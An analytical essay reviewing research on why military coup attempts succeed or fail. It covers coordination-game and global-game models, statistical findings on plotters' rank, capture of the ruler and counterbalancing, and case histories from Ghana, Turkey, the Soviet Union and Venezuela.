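So far p has been a number that plotters estimate. In an actual coup it depends largely on officers outside the plot, who are caught by surprise and must decide quickly whom to obey. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reviews the best-known account of their decision, Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014). Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that they had backed the side they expected to win, because they had to think of themselves and their soldiers, and that their own politics had little to do with it. Singh therefore rejected the older view that a coup is a kind of election among officers, who back whichever side they prefer. He also rejected the view that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more competent side wins, because both sides want to rule the country and are reluctant to wreck it,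 so the losing side usually gives up before a real fight.

Singh concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to be on the side that most others join. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that officers on the spot can barely tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

An officer's preferences may matter little, as a small example shows. Suppose that ending up on the winning side is worth 1 to him and ending up on the losing side is worth −3.

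| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officer backs the plotters | +1 | −3 |
| Officer backs the government | −3 | +1 |

If he has no preference, he joins the plotters as soon as he thinks they have more than a 50 percent chance. If he is loyal to the government, and acting on that loyalty is worth an extra 0.8 to him whatever happens, he still joins the plotters once he thinks their chance is above 60 percent. The more he stands to lose by picking the wrong side, the less his loyalty matters.

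If most officers are in this position, their expectations can decide the outcome. They join a coup they all expect to succeed, which makes it succeed, and stay away from one they all expect to fail, which makes it fail. An unpopular coup can therefore succeed and a popular one can fail. In Singh's account of the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that officers were deserting the plotters in large numbers, and the plotters, no longer sure of their own troops, cancelled their attack on the parliament.

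Public announcements are especially important in such a game because, unlike private messages, they let each officer know what his colleagues have heard. An officer who hears a national broadcast knows that the others have heard it too, and that they know he has. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and according to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh took much of his argument from Michael Chwe's work on the subject. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh uses "making a fact" to mean convincing senior officers that most of the army has already joined the coup, whether or not it has. Governments can also use broadcasts to convince officers that a coup will fail. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition*, Singh credited King Juan Carlos of Spain with defeating the coup of 1981 by appearing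 on television in uniform to oppose it.

Orbach, a historian, broadly accepts the theory but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. In February 1936 junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some of the army's leaders were inclined to support them. Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to put the rising down, after which no one important could stay on the rebels' side. In Germany in July 1944, both the conspirators and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive.

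The example above allows for such cases, since no estimate of the plotters' chances will win over an officer to whom loyalty is worth 4 or more. But ideology can also work through expectations. A Japanese officer who cared nothing for the emperor could still be sure that his colleagues would obey, and that was reason enough to obey too. So Orbach's cases count against Singh's claim that ideology is irrelevant, but much less against the idea that officers do what they expect their colleagues to do.

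Orbach also objects to the evidence. Singh's sample starts in 1950, so it leaves out the interwar coups in Europe, China and Japan. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. And in Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a television station and announced that they had won, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone. It is harder for either side to settle what everyone expects when people have many sources of news.

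First-time plotters therefore find p hard to estimate, because they have to guess what officers will believe about other officers when it is too risky to ask.

### The coordination game with private signals

Singh's game has two possible outcomes, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed a way to resolve this, which Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later developed. In their approach, called a global game, nobody knows exactly how strong the government is, and each player has a slightly different private impression of it.

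These small differences are enough to produce a single outcome. An officer who thinks the government is about to collapse will join whatever the others do. A colleague with a slightly less favourable impression of the coup's chances knows he can count on such officers, so he joins too, and so on through officers with less and less favourable impressions. The same reasoning works in the other direction, starting from officers who think the government unbeatable and stay loyal whatever happens. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and only officers with a more favourable impression than that join.

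Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, built a model of coups on this idea. They write about "citizens" but say that the players could as well be officers. A government's strength is the share of players who must join for the coup to succeed. A player who joins a successful coup gains b, and one who joins a failed coup loses k. The cutoff follows in three steps when private impressions are very accurate:

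1. A player exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between joining and staying out, so he must put the chance of success at k / (b + k). This has the same form as the launch threshold, but here it governs the decision to join a coup that others have started.
2. He cannot tell whether his impression is more or less favourable than his colleagues'. As far as he knows, any share of them, from none to all, might be joining. If the coup needs a share s, he puts the chance that enough will join at 1 − s.
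3. Setting 1 − s equal to k / (b + k) gives s = b / (b + k). Coups succeed against governments weaker than this and fail against stronger ones.

If the gain and the loss are equal, a coup will bring down any government that half the players could overthrow. If the gain is twice the loss, the share rises to two thirds.

The model has no public broadcast, which is central to Singh's account. The players share the country's record, meaning what anyone would expect of such a government, and each adds his private impression to it. There is also some doubt that people reason this way. Baker and colleagues cite one set of laboratory experiments that gave the theory only limited support and another in which the assumption that people think just a few steps ahead fit the results better.

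### Two models that join the launch to the struggle

Capozza's *When Coups Win* combines the decision to launch with the choice of sides. Its plotters launch as soon as they reach their threshold, and their chances of success depend on which other members of the elite will join them.

The model's distinctive assumption is that the winners purge the losers. In a protest, a sympathiser can stay at home, let others take the risk and enjoy the result. An officer with troops cannot safely stay out if whoever wins will punish those who did not help. Capozza concludes that undecided officers hurry to choose a side. It is well established that winners carry out purges, but Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, argue that dictators who come to power by coup weigh the advantages and disadvantages when deciding whom to remove. An officer on the losing side may therefore have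 a fair chance of being spared, which would weaken the pressure to choose early.

The first set of predictions concerns the success rate. If the rate depends only on the plotters' stakes, as Capozza argues, we can infer those stakes from it. A success rate r implies that L / W = r / (1 − r), so a rate of 50 percent means that plotters fear failure about as much as they value success, and a rate of 67 percent means that they fear it twice as much. Capozza holds that the plotters' stakes explain why the rate is near one half, why it has barely changed while attempts have become rare, and why it is highest for the groups with the least firepower. On this account, more firepower would bring a group to its threshold for launching more often but would not raise its success rate once there.

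Another set of predictions concerns terror. A reputation for savagery helps plotters at first, because officers are afraid to be on the other side when the plotters win. But purges also harm those who carry them out, and beyond some point officers see little reason to join a junta that may turn on them next. At the extreme, the risk of a coup disappears because the state is no longer worth taking. Capozza finds that indiscriminate terror brings governments down, while selective terror protects them. One possible explanation comes from the launch formula. If a ruler punishes people at random, loyalty is no protection, so doing nothing becomes dangerous for everyone and the threshold falls. If he punishes only those who plot, loyal officers are safe and have good reason to stay loyal.

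These ideas fit the known facts, but the success rates were known before Capozza built the model, so the fit is weak evidence for it. A stronger test would be whether plotters succeed more often in countries that usually execute those who fail, since plotters there should demand better odds. Venezuela's 13 straight failures are hard to reconcile with the model, because its formula implies that those plotters valued success enormously or hardly feared failure. If they instead misjudged their chances or faced unusually secure governments, the success rate there depends on more than what the plotters stood to gain or lose.

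Baker and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. In their model, an attempt occurs whenever the benefit of a successful coup is positive, however strong the government is. The government's strength affects only whether the attempt succeeds. They estimated attempts and outcomes together, using Cline Center data for about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. The data contain 839 country-years with a coup, 376 of them with a successful one.

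Countries that were richer, growing faster, more democratic or longer without a change of regime had fewer coup attempts. The estimates of what makes a government strong are much less certain, because only years with a coup provide evidence about it. Surprisingly, governments with more coup-proofing appear to be weaker. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because threatened governments are the ones that adopt it. The selection effect is another possible explanation. If plotters move against a well-protected ruler only when they have some hidden advantage, the attempts that take place will succeed unusually often, and the protection will look useless or even harmful.

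Baker and colleagues needed to know how many people joined each coup to estimate how accurate the players' private impressions are. They had no such counts, so they treated coups labeled popular in the data as large and those labeled conspiracies as small. All 198 small coups failed. This probably results from the labels, because the Cline Center's conspiracies never reached an attempt and so could not succeed. Without them, 376 of 641 coup-years were successful, or 59 percent, compared with 45 percent in the full set.

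Estimates of how much players know depend on the same labels. In three of the five versions of the model, the spread of errors in private impressions is about as large as the spread of governments' actual strength around what their records would suggest, so a player who combined the two sensibly would give his own impression and the country's record equal weight. Baker and colleagues nevertheless describe the first spread as typically about 1.75 times the second, in which case his own impression would get only about a quarter of the weight. Either figure implies that officers have limited private insight into whether a particular coup will succeed, which would fit Singh's emphasis on what they hear in public.

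Baker and colleagues also used the 398 coup-years with complete data to simulate how history would have differed under other conditions. When they made governments weaker, successes rose by about 16 percent and the number of attempts did not change. In Capozza's model, by contrast, weaker governments would face more attempts, and the success rate would stay the same.

The two models also predict different effects of a larger prize on the success rate. By the launch formula, a more valuable office makes plotters accept worse odds, so attempts become more common and less successful. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a larger prize persuades more people to join, so attempts become more common and, other things equal, more successful. Their simulation gives little help in choosing between the two. Making every country more democratic, which lowers the value of a coup in the model, reduced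 attempts by 7 percent but barely changed the success rate, which went from 43.5 to 43.9 percent.

Their estimates also could not show that stronger governments deter attempts, because the estimates were based on the assumption that strength has no effect on whether anyone tries. To decide between the models, a researcher would have to find governments that became stronger for some reason unrelated to how much officers wanted power, and see whether attempts became less frequent or less likely to succeed.

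Baker and colleagues also treat each country in each year as a separate game, so a coup in a neighboring country cannot change what officers think the prize is worth or how they expect other officers to behave. They list spillovers between countries among the extensions still to be made.

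## Statistical studies of which attempts succeed

Models of coups differ on whether a strong government stops officers from trying or only from succeeding. Most researchers who study outcomes begin with a simpler question. They classify attempts as successes or failures and look for what the successes have in common. One of the strongest patterns they have found is that success depends on the position of the person leading the attempt.

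### Rank and political position

Singh sorted his 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 by their leaders' place in the military. Generals usually led the attempts from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, made up the middle, and soldiers, sergeants and officers up to captain made up the bottom. The middle and bottom together accounted for 197 attempts. After allowing for a range of economic, political and military conditions, Singh found that attempts succeeded more often when their leaders ranked higher. According to Sutton's (2016) review, Singh also used fixed effects, which compare attempts within the same country and so remove the influence of anything constant about it. His statistical case rests on only one other factor, the outcome of a country's earlier coups, with plotters doing better where earlier plotters had won.

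Albrecht and colleagues show how wide the gap can be, though they sort coup leaders by political position. Their elite officers are defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the armed services and members of ruling juntas. They class everyone else as combat officers, who serve in the army but have no share in power. The counts below are calculated from their totals and rates for 1950 to 2017.

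| Leaders | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |

The overall rate of about one half is therefore an average of two very different rates. The mix of plotters also accounts for nearly all the variation between regions. The expected successes in the next table are the number there would be if each kind of officer succeeded at the same rate everywhere.

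| Region | Attempts | Attempts by combat officers | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 119 | 82 | 83 |
| Americas | 142 | 82 | 70 | 71 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Asia | 62 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Europe | 15 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Success rates differ so little between regions that a close match is not hard to get. Still, Asia has the smallest share of coups by combat officers and the highest success rate, as expected from the two rates.

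Albrecht and colleagues compare raw success rates without controls, so the gap between senior and junior plotters includes the effects of other things that go with high position. Singh attributes the gap to credibility, because a general who announces that the army has taken over is easier to believe than a captain who does the same.

Sutton objects that higher-ranking plotters could just as well succeed because they command more force. Colonels and majors control troops most directly yet succeed less often than generals, which counts against this explanation, but generals can give orders to those same colonels. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, notes that generals can sometimes commit soldiers who do not know they are taking part in a coup, and that generals know how the government plans to defend itself. Credibility, force, obedience and inside knowledge all increase with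 rank, so a variable for rank cannot separate their effects.

Singh's Ghanaian cases are also inconclusive. In 1967 junior officers nearly overthrew the ruling military council, and Singh attributes their near success to their control of information, which discouraged senior officers from opposing them. Beth Rabinowitz, who reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge, points out that the attempt collapsed when loyal mid-level officers confronted and arrested the plotters. She takes this as evidence that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

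Part of the gap may arise because officers with comfortable posts should demand better odds before attempting a coup. Suppose again that success is worth 100 and failure −100, and that each group's success rate equals the lowest odds it would accept. Elite officers would then succeed 76 percent of the time if doing nothing were worth 53 to them, and combat officers 29 percent of the time if it were worth −42. Nobody has measured these values, but such differences could produce the whole gap even if both groups were equally good at staging coups.

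Recording who led a coup is also difficult. Albrecht's list and De Bruin's data on rank have 381 coups in common. Among these, 49 coups by combat officers had a general among the plotters, and 40 by elite officers had none. Researchers could use these 89 cases to test whether rank or political position matters more, but they would need to check when each general joined. If generals join coups that are already winning, as Singh's own theory implies some will, researchers will overestimate how much generals help coups succeed.

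### Capturing the ruler

Matthews used press reports, biographies and histories to determine whether plotters detained the ruler at any point during 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded. He counted a ruler as captured even if the ruler later escaped or the plotters killed him while holding him, but not if they surrounded him without ever seizing him.

Plotters who captured the ruler had about an 84 percent chance of success, compared with about 25 percent for those who did not. These estimates are for an otherwise typical attempt and control for whether a general led it, regime type, army size and funding, income, growth, recent revolutions, time since the last coup and the Cold War. The result held when Matthews used a different list of coups, the Colpus dataset.

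A difference of 59 points is very large, but capture and success are partly the same event. Most successful coups end with the ruler captured, and Matthews's data record whether plotters caught him but not when. In some cases soldiers may have arrested a president after his defenders had given up, so that winning led to the capture. The 2020 coup in Mali could be read either way. Soldiers seized President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, and he resigned on television. The National Guard, whose job included protecting political buildings, guarded embassies but otherwise did not intervene. Its passivity may have followed from the capture, or it may have made the capture possible.

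Powell and Thyne list 475 attempts for the same years, 88 more than Matthews used. He says he removed a small number of self-coups and corrected one event the original list had placed in the wrong country, but these changes would explain only a few of the missing cases.

Matthews also studied what keeps plotters from capturing the ruler. They did so in an estimated 56 percent of attempts where there was no presidential guard, a small force outside the army's command that protects the leader, and in 28 percent where there was one. When generals led, the figures were 69 percent without a guard and 39 percent with one. A guard therefore cancels much, but not all, of the advantage that generals have.

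Together, his two results suggest that a guard lowers a coup's chance of success from roughly 58 percent (0.56 × 0.84 + 0.44 × 0.25) to roughly 42 percent (0.28 × 0.84 + 0.72 × 0.25). This assumes that a guard affects the outcome only by preventing capture. If a guard also discourages other units from joining the plotters, the real effect is larger.

Matthews illustrates the difference with two presidents. In November 1960 rebel troops attacked the palace of Ngo Dinh Diem in Saigon, and his guard held them off until two loyal divisions arrived. Sheikh Mujib of Bangladesh had built a militia of 30,000 men as a counterweight to his army, but he had no presidential guard. In August 1975 soldiers led by junior officers broke into his house and killed him, while others kept the militia in its barracks. Diem's survival in 1960 had depended on the loyal divisions as well as his guard, and in 1963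 his own generals overthrew him and he was killed.

Matthews's estimate of how guards affect capture makes them look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out attempts in which the guard itself took part in the plot. Leaving these out makes sense for measuring how well loyal guards protect a ruler. But a ruler deciding whether to create a guard cannot know that it will stay loyal, so the average benefit to him must be smaller.

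### Why attempts alone give a distorted answer

Studies that look only at attempts are subject to the selection effect, because plotters have already reacted to many of the conditions being studied. Suppose that 100 groups of plotters have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and that each attempts a coup if its chance is above 50 percent. Fifty groups will make an attempt, and on average 75 percent of them will succeed. If every ruler then gains a guard that lowers each group's chance by 20 points, only the 30 groups that started above 70 percent will still make an attempt. Their chances now range from 50 to 80 percent, so on average 65 percent will succeed, a drop of only 10 points.

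The guard cut every plot's chance of success by 20 percentage points, but a comparison of attempts shows a fall of only ten. The comparison misses the rest of the effect because the guard also prevented 20 attempts, which a regression on attempts leaves out. Adding more control variables doesn't help, because the prevented attempts are not in the data. Fixed effects don't help either, since plotters within a single country also choose when to act.

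The distortion is worst for conditions that plotters can see in advance, such as a large palace guard, and smaller for those that surprise them, such as a ruler being away from home. With rank, it can instead exaggerate a difference, if generals are choosier about when to attempt a coup. Matthews checked his finding about guards with a two-stage model that estimates the decision to attempt as well as the capture, and the finding held. Albrecht and colleagues do not make this correction to the success rates they report.

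### Counterbalancing and military spending

Powell's dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), estimated coup attempts and outcomes together for 151 states between 1962 and 2008. His article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* covers 1961 to 2000. He compared money and equipment for the army with counterbalancing. In most rows below, the rise is from the 20th to the 80th percentile, or roughly from low to high.

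| A rise in | Effect on attempts | Effect on success, given an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per soldier | Yearly risk falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | Success less likely |
| Armoured vehicles per soldier | Risk falls by 31% | No clear effect |
| Paramilitary share of all armed personnel | No clear effect | Success 31% less likely |
| Counterbalancing index (number and size of rival forces) | No clear effect | Chance falls from 69% to 36% |
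| Number of separate ground forces | No clear effect | Chance falls from 77% to 22% |

Money and equipment seem to make soldiers less willing to attempt a coup, while rival forces make their attempts more likely to fail. Powell found that attempts succeeded less often in countries that spent more per soldier, though he had expected the opposite. He attributes this to the rest of the army also being content, which gives it a reason to resist the few who rebel.

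His evidence on rival forces is limited, despite the large effects he reports. Much of it comes from *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey that at first covered only states with at least 5,000 soldiers and so left out many African countries. The model that includes the counterbalancing index drops 49 countries and more than 71 percent of the observations, and the index ends in 1986.

De Bruin (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Preventing Coups d'État*, which combined statistics from her own data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies. According to a summary by Hamilton College, where she teaches, counterbalancing makes attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist rather than by making plots harder to organise. Members of a palace guard or militia can expect the new rulers to demote or disband them, so they have more to fear from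 a coup than ordinary soldiers do. Twelve of the 16 attempts failed, and the threat of resistance appeared in the case histories far more often than trouble coordinating.

A strong army might explain both why a ruler creates rival forces (counterbalancing) and how a coup turns out. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that she found only weak correlations between military strength and either counterbalancing or coup success. She also found that counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts, and that creating a new rival force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year. She acknowledges that she cannot rule out that rulers create such forces because they already expect a coup.

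The economists Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt studied the causes of coups in *When to Expect a Coup D'État* (2016). They used extreme bounds analysis, which re-estimates a model with many combinations of control variables to see which factors matter in nearly all of them. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) cites their work and likewise doubts that counterbalancing is a good way to prevent coups. The reviewer also asks how the results for coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing. Powell's three measures give a partial answer. With each of them, counterbalancing lowers the estimated chance of success, by amounts ranging from 31 to 72 percent of its starting value.

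If rival forces lower the chance of success without reducing attempts, that seems to favour the model of Baker and colleagues, in which a government's strength affects only the outcome, over Capozza's, in which it affects mainly the number of attempts. But the launch formula can produce the same pattern if rival forces also make soldiers angry. Suppose that success is worth 100 and failure −100, and that a new militia lowers every plot's chance of success by 20 percentage points. If resentment of the militia also lowers the value of doing nothing from 0 to −40, the threshold for launching a coup falls from 50 to 30 percent. The same plots then go ahead, each with a chance 20 points lower. De Bruin's finding that new rival forces are followed by more attempts suggests that such resentment is real, though the same pattern would appear if rulers created the forces because they already feared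 a coup.

De Bruin found that a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war when the ruler has rival forces to counterbalance the army. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with its 1965 coup, which started a war. Matthews uses the 1965 coup to show the value of capturing the ruler, because most of the armed forces stayed passive once the plotters held President Reid Cabral. The National Police, a counterweight to the army, joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared. Both accounts can be right, because capturing Reid Cabral removed him from office but did not settle who would replace him.

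### Coups during civil wars

Civil war changes who wants to overthrow a ruler and what they have to lose. In *Who Punishes the Leader*, Sudduth cites her research with Curtis Bell showing that a coup attempt is about 82 percent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. Nearly one in four coup attempts since 1950 took place during civil wars.

Sudduth examined who led wartime coup attempts between 1989 and 2015. When a ruler responsible for a war is losing it, the danger comes from outside his ruling coalition, typically from junior and middle-ranking officers. They do the fighting, and nobody will blame them for starting the war if they end it. Ministers and senior commanders hold back because anyone who takes over from inside the government inherits the blame. When the ruler is not responsible for the war, insiders are more likely than outsiders to plot a coup.

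She does not test whether wartime attempts succeed, but her findings suggest that attempts against a ruler who started a losing war should usually fail, if outsiders do as badly in war as they do in general. The launch formula predicts the same, because an officer who expects to die at the front has less to lose and should accept worse odds. This is only a tendency, however. In Sierra Leone in 1992, Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers, short of pay and weapons in a war that was going badly, overthrew President Momoh.

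### What is left for skill

Predicting that attempts led by elite officers succeed and those led by combat officers fail gives the right outcome for 349 of the 477 attempts in Albrecht's data, or 73 percent. Predicting failure every time is right for 52 percent. The 128 attempts that the first rule gets wrong are 45 failures led by elite officers and 83 successes led by combat officers.

Luck alone would produce about as many of these surprises, so they do not by themselves show skill. If every elite attempt had exactly a 76 percent chance of success, regardless of how well its leaders planned, about 45 of the 191 would still be expected to fail. The variation that position does not explain also reflects units that unexpectedly stayed loyal, bad weather, rumours and errors in the data.

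Controlling for plotters' rank does not isolate their skill. Officers become chiefs of staff partly because they are good at making allies and reading rivals, which would also help them in a coup. When researchers control for rank, they remove some of the effect of that ability along with the effects of the troops and the title. Whether plotters capture the ruler is the closest measure these studies have of how well they carried out the coup, but it also depends on his guard and on chance. Matthews uses rank as a stand-in for the quality of the plotters' plans, reasoning that generals have better staff and information.

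None of these studies measures the plotters' own experience. Singh's variable for earlier outcomes and the variables that Powell and Matthews use for the time since the last coup describe the country, so an officer who had fought in two earlier coups there would get the same value as one who had never seen any. Rabinowitz doubts that soldiers can learn much about a new leader even from their country's record, since they can blame past failures on the incompetence of the earlier plotters.

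A researcher could fill part of this gap by following named plotters from one attempt to the next. Albrecht and colleagues have identified the leaders of each coup in their list, and they plan to add details such as ideology, ethnic background and branch of service. But comparing first attempts with later ones would have its own selection effect, because those who try again are mostly people who failed once and received little or no punishment. If they did better the second time, they might have learned from the first attempt, or powerful friends might have protected them after the failure and helped them again later.

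## Case histories of first and repeated attempts

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of plotters' first attempts with their later ones. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre identified the leaders of 474 coups and describe them by rank and by whether they were soldiers or civilians, but don't mention earlier attempts. Following particular plotters, or counting outcomes in a list that names coup leaders, can give a rougher idea of whether a second attempt goes better.

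### Ghana, 1967 to 1981

Singh's main evidence about how attempts unfold comes from Ghana. According to Good Authority, he drew on hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts there between 1967 and 1981. The attempts are easy to compare because they all took place in one small army, and plotters came from every level of it. Marshall's early list for the Center for Systemic Peace, *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, has eight attempts in Ghana from 1966 to 1981.

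| Date | Leader named | Outcome | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1966 | General Joseph Ankrah | Success | 27 |
| April 1967 | Lieutenant Samuel Arthur | Failure | 4 |
| January 1972 | Lieutenant Colonel Ignatius Acheampong | Success | 0 |
| May 1977 | Lieutenant Colonel George Minyila | Failure | 0 |
| July 1978 | General Fred Akuffo | Success | 0 |
| 15 May 1979 | Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings | Failure | 1 |
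| 4 June 1979 | Jerry Rawlings | Success | 13 |
| 31 December 1981 | Supporters of Rawlings | Success | 50 |

Marshall took the names from press reports, accusations and trials, so the people named are not always the organisers. Ankrah, for instance, was a retired general whom the organisers of the 1966 coup put in office.

Until 1979, attempts led by higher-ranking officers fared better. Arthur, the most junior leader, brought armoured cars to Accra from a garrison near the Togolese border, and his men killed General Kotoka, a leading member of the ruling council. Arthur apparently expected the confusion, which Singh calls a "fog of coup", to last until the army joined him. But as a lieutenant he could not order more senior officers to join, and loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters. The government soon executed Arthur, so he could not apply what he had learned to another attempt.

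Rawlings was also a junior officer, and his attempt in May 1979 also failed. According to Mail & Guardian's *The coup that changed Ghana forever* (2021), the generals had promised elections for June, but this did not satisfy Ghanaians because three coups by senior officers had badly damaged the army's reputation. A military tribunal tried Rawlings and six others. He took responsibility for the mutiny and asked the court to free his men, and people in the courtroom cheered. Africa Confidential's *What will Rawlings do?* (1979) reports that he was sentenced to death, though other accounts mention only the trial.

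Jerry Rawlings's trial made him more popular, especially with young people and the lower ranks, according to GhanaWeb (2025). Less than three weeks after his failed coup attempt, soldiers broke him out of prison and overthrew Akuffo's government.

Rawlings's second attempt went better, but he had not planned it. He was in a cell when it began, and he cannot have learned much about running a coup since the first. His trial, however, had shown soldiers who hated the generals how many others felt the same, which they could not tell before May, because the whole country had followed it. If Singh is right that soldiers join the side they expect others to join, the trial may have helped Rawlings in the way a national broadcast helps other plotters. Expectations were not the only factor in the June coup, though. The army commander, Major General Odartey-Wellington, led troops against the mutineers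 and died in the fighting.

Rawlings handed power to an elected president, Hilla Limann, in September 1979. Twenty-seven months later he took power again and set up a council of three soldiers and three civilians with himself as chair, according to Haynes (2023), in *Revolutionary populism and democracy in Ghana*. The council ruled until January 1993.

Of all the cases here, the 1981 coup is the best candidate for showing that experience helps. Rawlings succeeded even though Limann's government had retired him from the air force, leaving him without a command. But he was also well known, which another plotter with the same experience might not have been. Brittain, in *Ghana's Precarious Revolution*, describes the June 1979 and 1981 coups as the work of rank-and-file soldiers, unlike the three takeovers before them, which officers had organised. She adds that urban workers supported the 1981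 coup at once. By then, discontented soldiers expected each other to follow Rawlings, and the officers who might have stopped him had lost much of their authority.

Rawlings's government survived coup attempts in 1982 and 1983. Singh does not examine these, but Rabinowitz, writing for The Strategy Bridge, suggests that they may have failed because the government was popular, regardless of what the plotters announced. If so, Rawlings's popularity helped him both as a plotter and as a ruler.

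### Talat Aydemir's two failures

Rawlings's circumstances changed so much between attempts that the effect of practice is hard to see. The two attempts led by Talat Aydemir, a Turkish colonel, were more alike. Both took place in Ankara, 15 months apart, and he relied on army cadets each time.

Aydemir had joined secret groups of officers in the 1950s, but he was serving in Korea when other members took power in May 1960. In February 1962 he commanded the army's officer school in Ankara. When the high command moved to transfer him and his allies, he called out the cadets and several other units.

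Fethi Gürcan, a major in the presidential guard, had surrounded the president's residence with the country's leaders inside, and asked Aydemir whether to arrest them. By the usual account, Aydemir told him to let them go. He seems to have expected senior commanders to side with him once they saw his strength, but they did not. Prime Minister İsmet İnönü promised not to prosecute the rebels if they surrendered, and they did so by the next morning. The army retired Aydemir.

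Talat Aydemir made his second coup attempt in Turkey on the night of 20 May 1963. His men seized the Ankara radio station and announced that the army had taken over. A loyal officer then got to the microphone and told listeners that it had not, and by morning loyal troops had defeated Aydemir's cadets. The government hanged Aydemir and his fellow plotter Fethi Gürcan in 1964.

Aydemir went into the second attempt with more experience but far less power. In 1962 he had commanded a school and could call on friends who commanded other units. In 1963 he was a civilian, many of those friends had lost their posts, and the government knew whom to watch. İnönü's leniency after the first attempt may also have led him to underestimate the punishment for failing again. The loss of his command after the first failure explains the second better than any lack of skill.

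Japanese officers who plotted coups in the 1930s repeatedly counted on superiors who were never firmly on their side. A group of mid-ranking officers called the Cherry Blossom Society twice planned to massacre the country's political leaders, using naval bombers and poison gas. Orbach found that they backed off both times, before anyone moved openly, because senior generals had withdrawn their support or were about to resist. Although these two recent examples could have warned them, a group of mostly lieutenants and captains made the same mistake in February 1936, when they launched an open attempt with more than a thousand soldiers. They killed several political and military leaders on the first day, but then became almost paralysed whenever they had to deal with a senior officer. On the third and fourth days their soldiers began to desert.

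### Moscow, Caracas and Ankara

Unlike Aydemir, the Soviet plotters of August 1991 had the two advantages associated with success in the statistical studies, high position and a captured ruler. The eight members of their emergency committee included the vice president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, and the plotters had confined President Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. Rabinowitz notes that all the high-level officers supported the attempt, which is why Singh chose it as a hard case for his theory that expectations matter more than force.

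The plotters of the August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union were used to giving orders through a chain of command, and they expected the country to obey. They did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, when they could have, and he reached the parliament building and organised resistance there. At the plotters' press conference, television viewers could see the acting president's hands shaking. The plotters then called off their assault on the parliament because they were unsure whether their troops would obey.

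Inexperience is a plausible explanation, because none of the eight plotters had ever had to persuade an army that was free to refuse. But Yeltsin's side had no practice at defeating a coup either, so it would be more accurate to say that it read the situation better on its first try. The plotters' age and rank may also have hurt them, since Yeltsin's supporters portrayed them as decrepit old men.

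Hugo Chávez had little rank but had prepared extensively. He was a lieutenant colonel of paratroopers who had started a secret group in Venezuela's army about ten years before the attempt of February 1992. His allies took several provincial cities, but in Caracas President Carlos Andrés Pérez escaped from the palace and spoke on television. According to Rabinowitz's summary, Singh argues that the attempt had widespread support but failed because the plotters put out a garbled message.

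Pérez's escape explains the failure just as well. Matthews estimates that only about a quarter of attempts succeed when plotters fail to catch the ruler. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a garbled message does more damage when the president is free to broadcast a clear one. Either way, Chávez had prepared for ten years without learning how the rest of the army would react.

The government let Chávez appear on live television to tell his comrades to surrender. He said the plotters had not achieved their aims "for now", and the short speech made him famous, much as the trial had done for Rawlings. In November 1992, while Chávez was still in prison, other officers tried again and failed. Like Aydemir's men in 1963, they took over a broadcaster, the state television channel, but could not make other officers believe what they announced on it.

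The Turkish army had more experience of coups than almost any other when plotters within it attempted one in July 2016. Its commanders had forced out governments in 1971 and 1980 by acting together. In 2016 the chief of the general staff refused to join, and the plotters took him hostage. They also began several hours early because the intelligence service had become suspicious. Commandos reached President Erdoğan's hotel after he had left.

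The plotters did occupy the state broadcaster TRT, the television channel CNN Türk and the newspaper Hürriyet, as Rabinowitz points out. Orbach attributes much of their defeat to the crowds who surrounded their tanks and to the opposition parties, which all denounced the coup. Singh thinks that civilians matter only if they can influence officers. The crowds may have done so, since an officer who had been told that the army was in control could see from the street that it was not.

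The plotters failed even though they included generals. They did not control the top of the chain of command, which the plotters of 1980 had controlled from the start. Their army's long history of coups did not make up for this, and the public had learned from it what a coup looks like.

### Famous cases and what participants remember

These cases became famous for reasons that make them unusual. One happened in a superpower, two made a future president well known, and the 2016 attempt played out on live television. Many failed attempts are small and end before most of the army has to choose a side.

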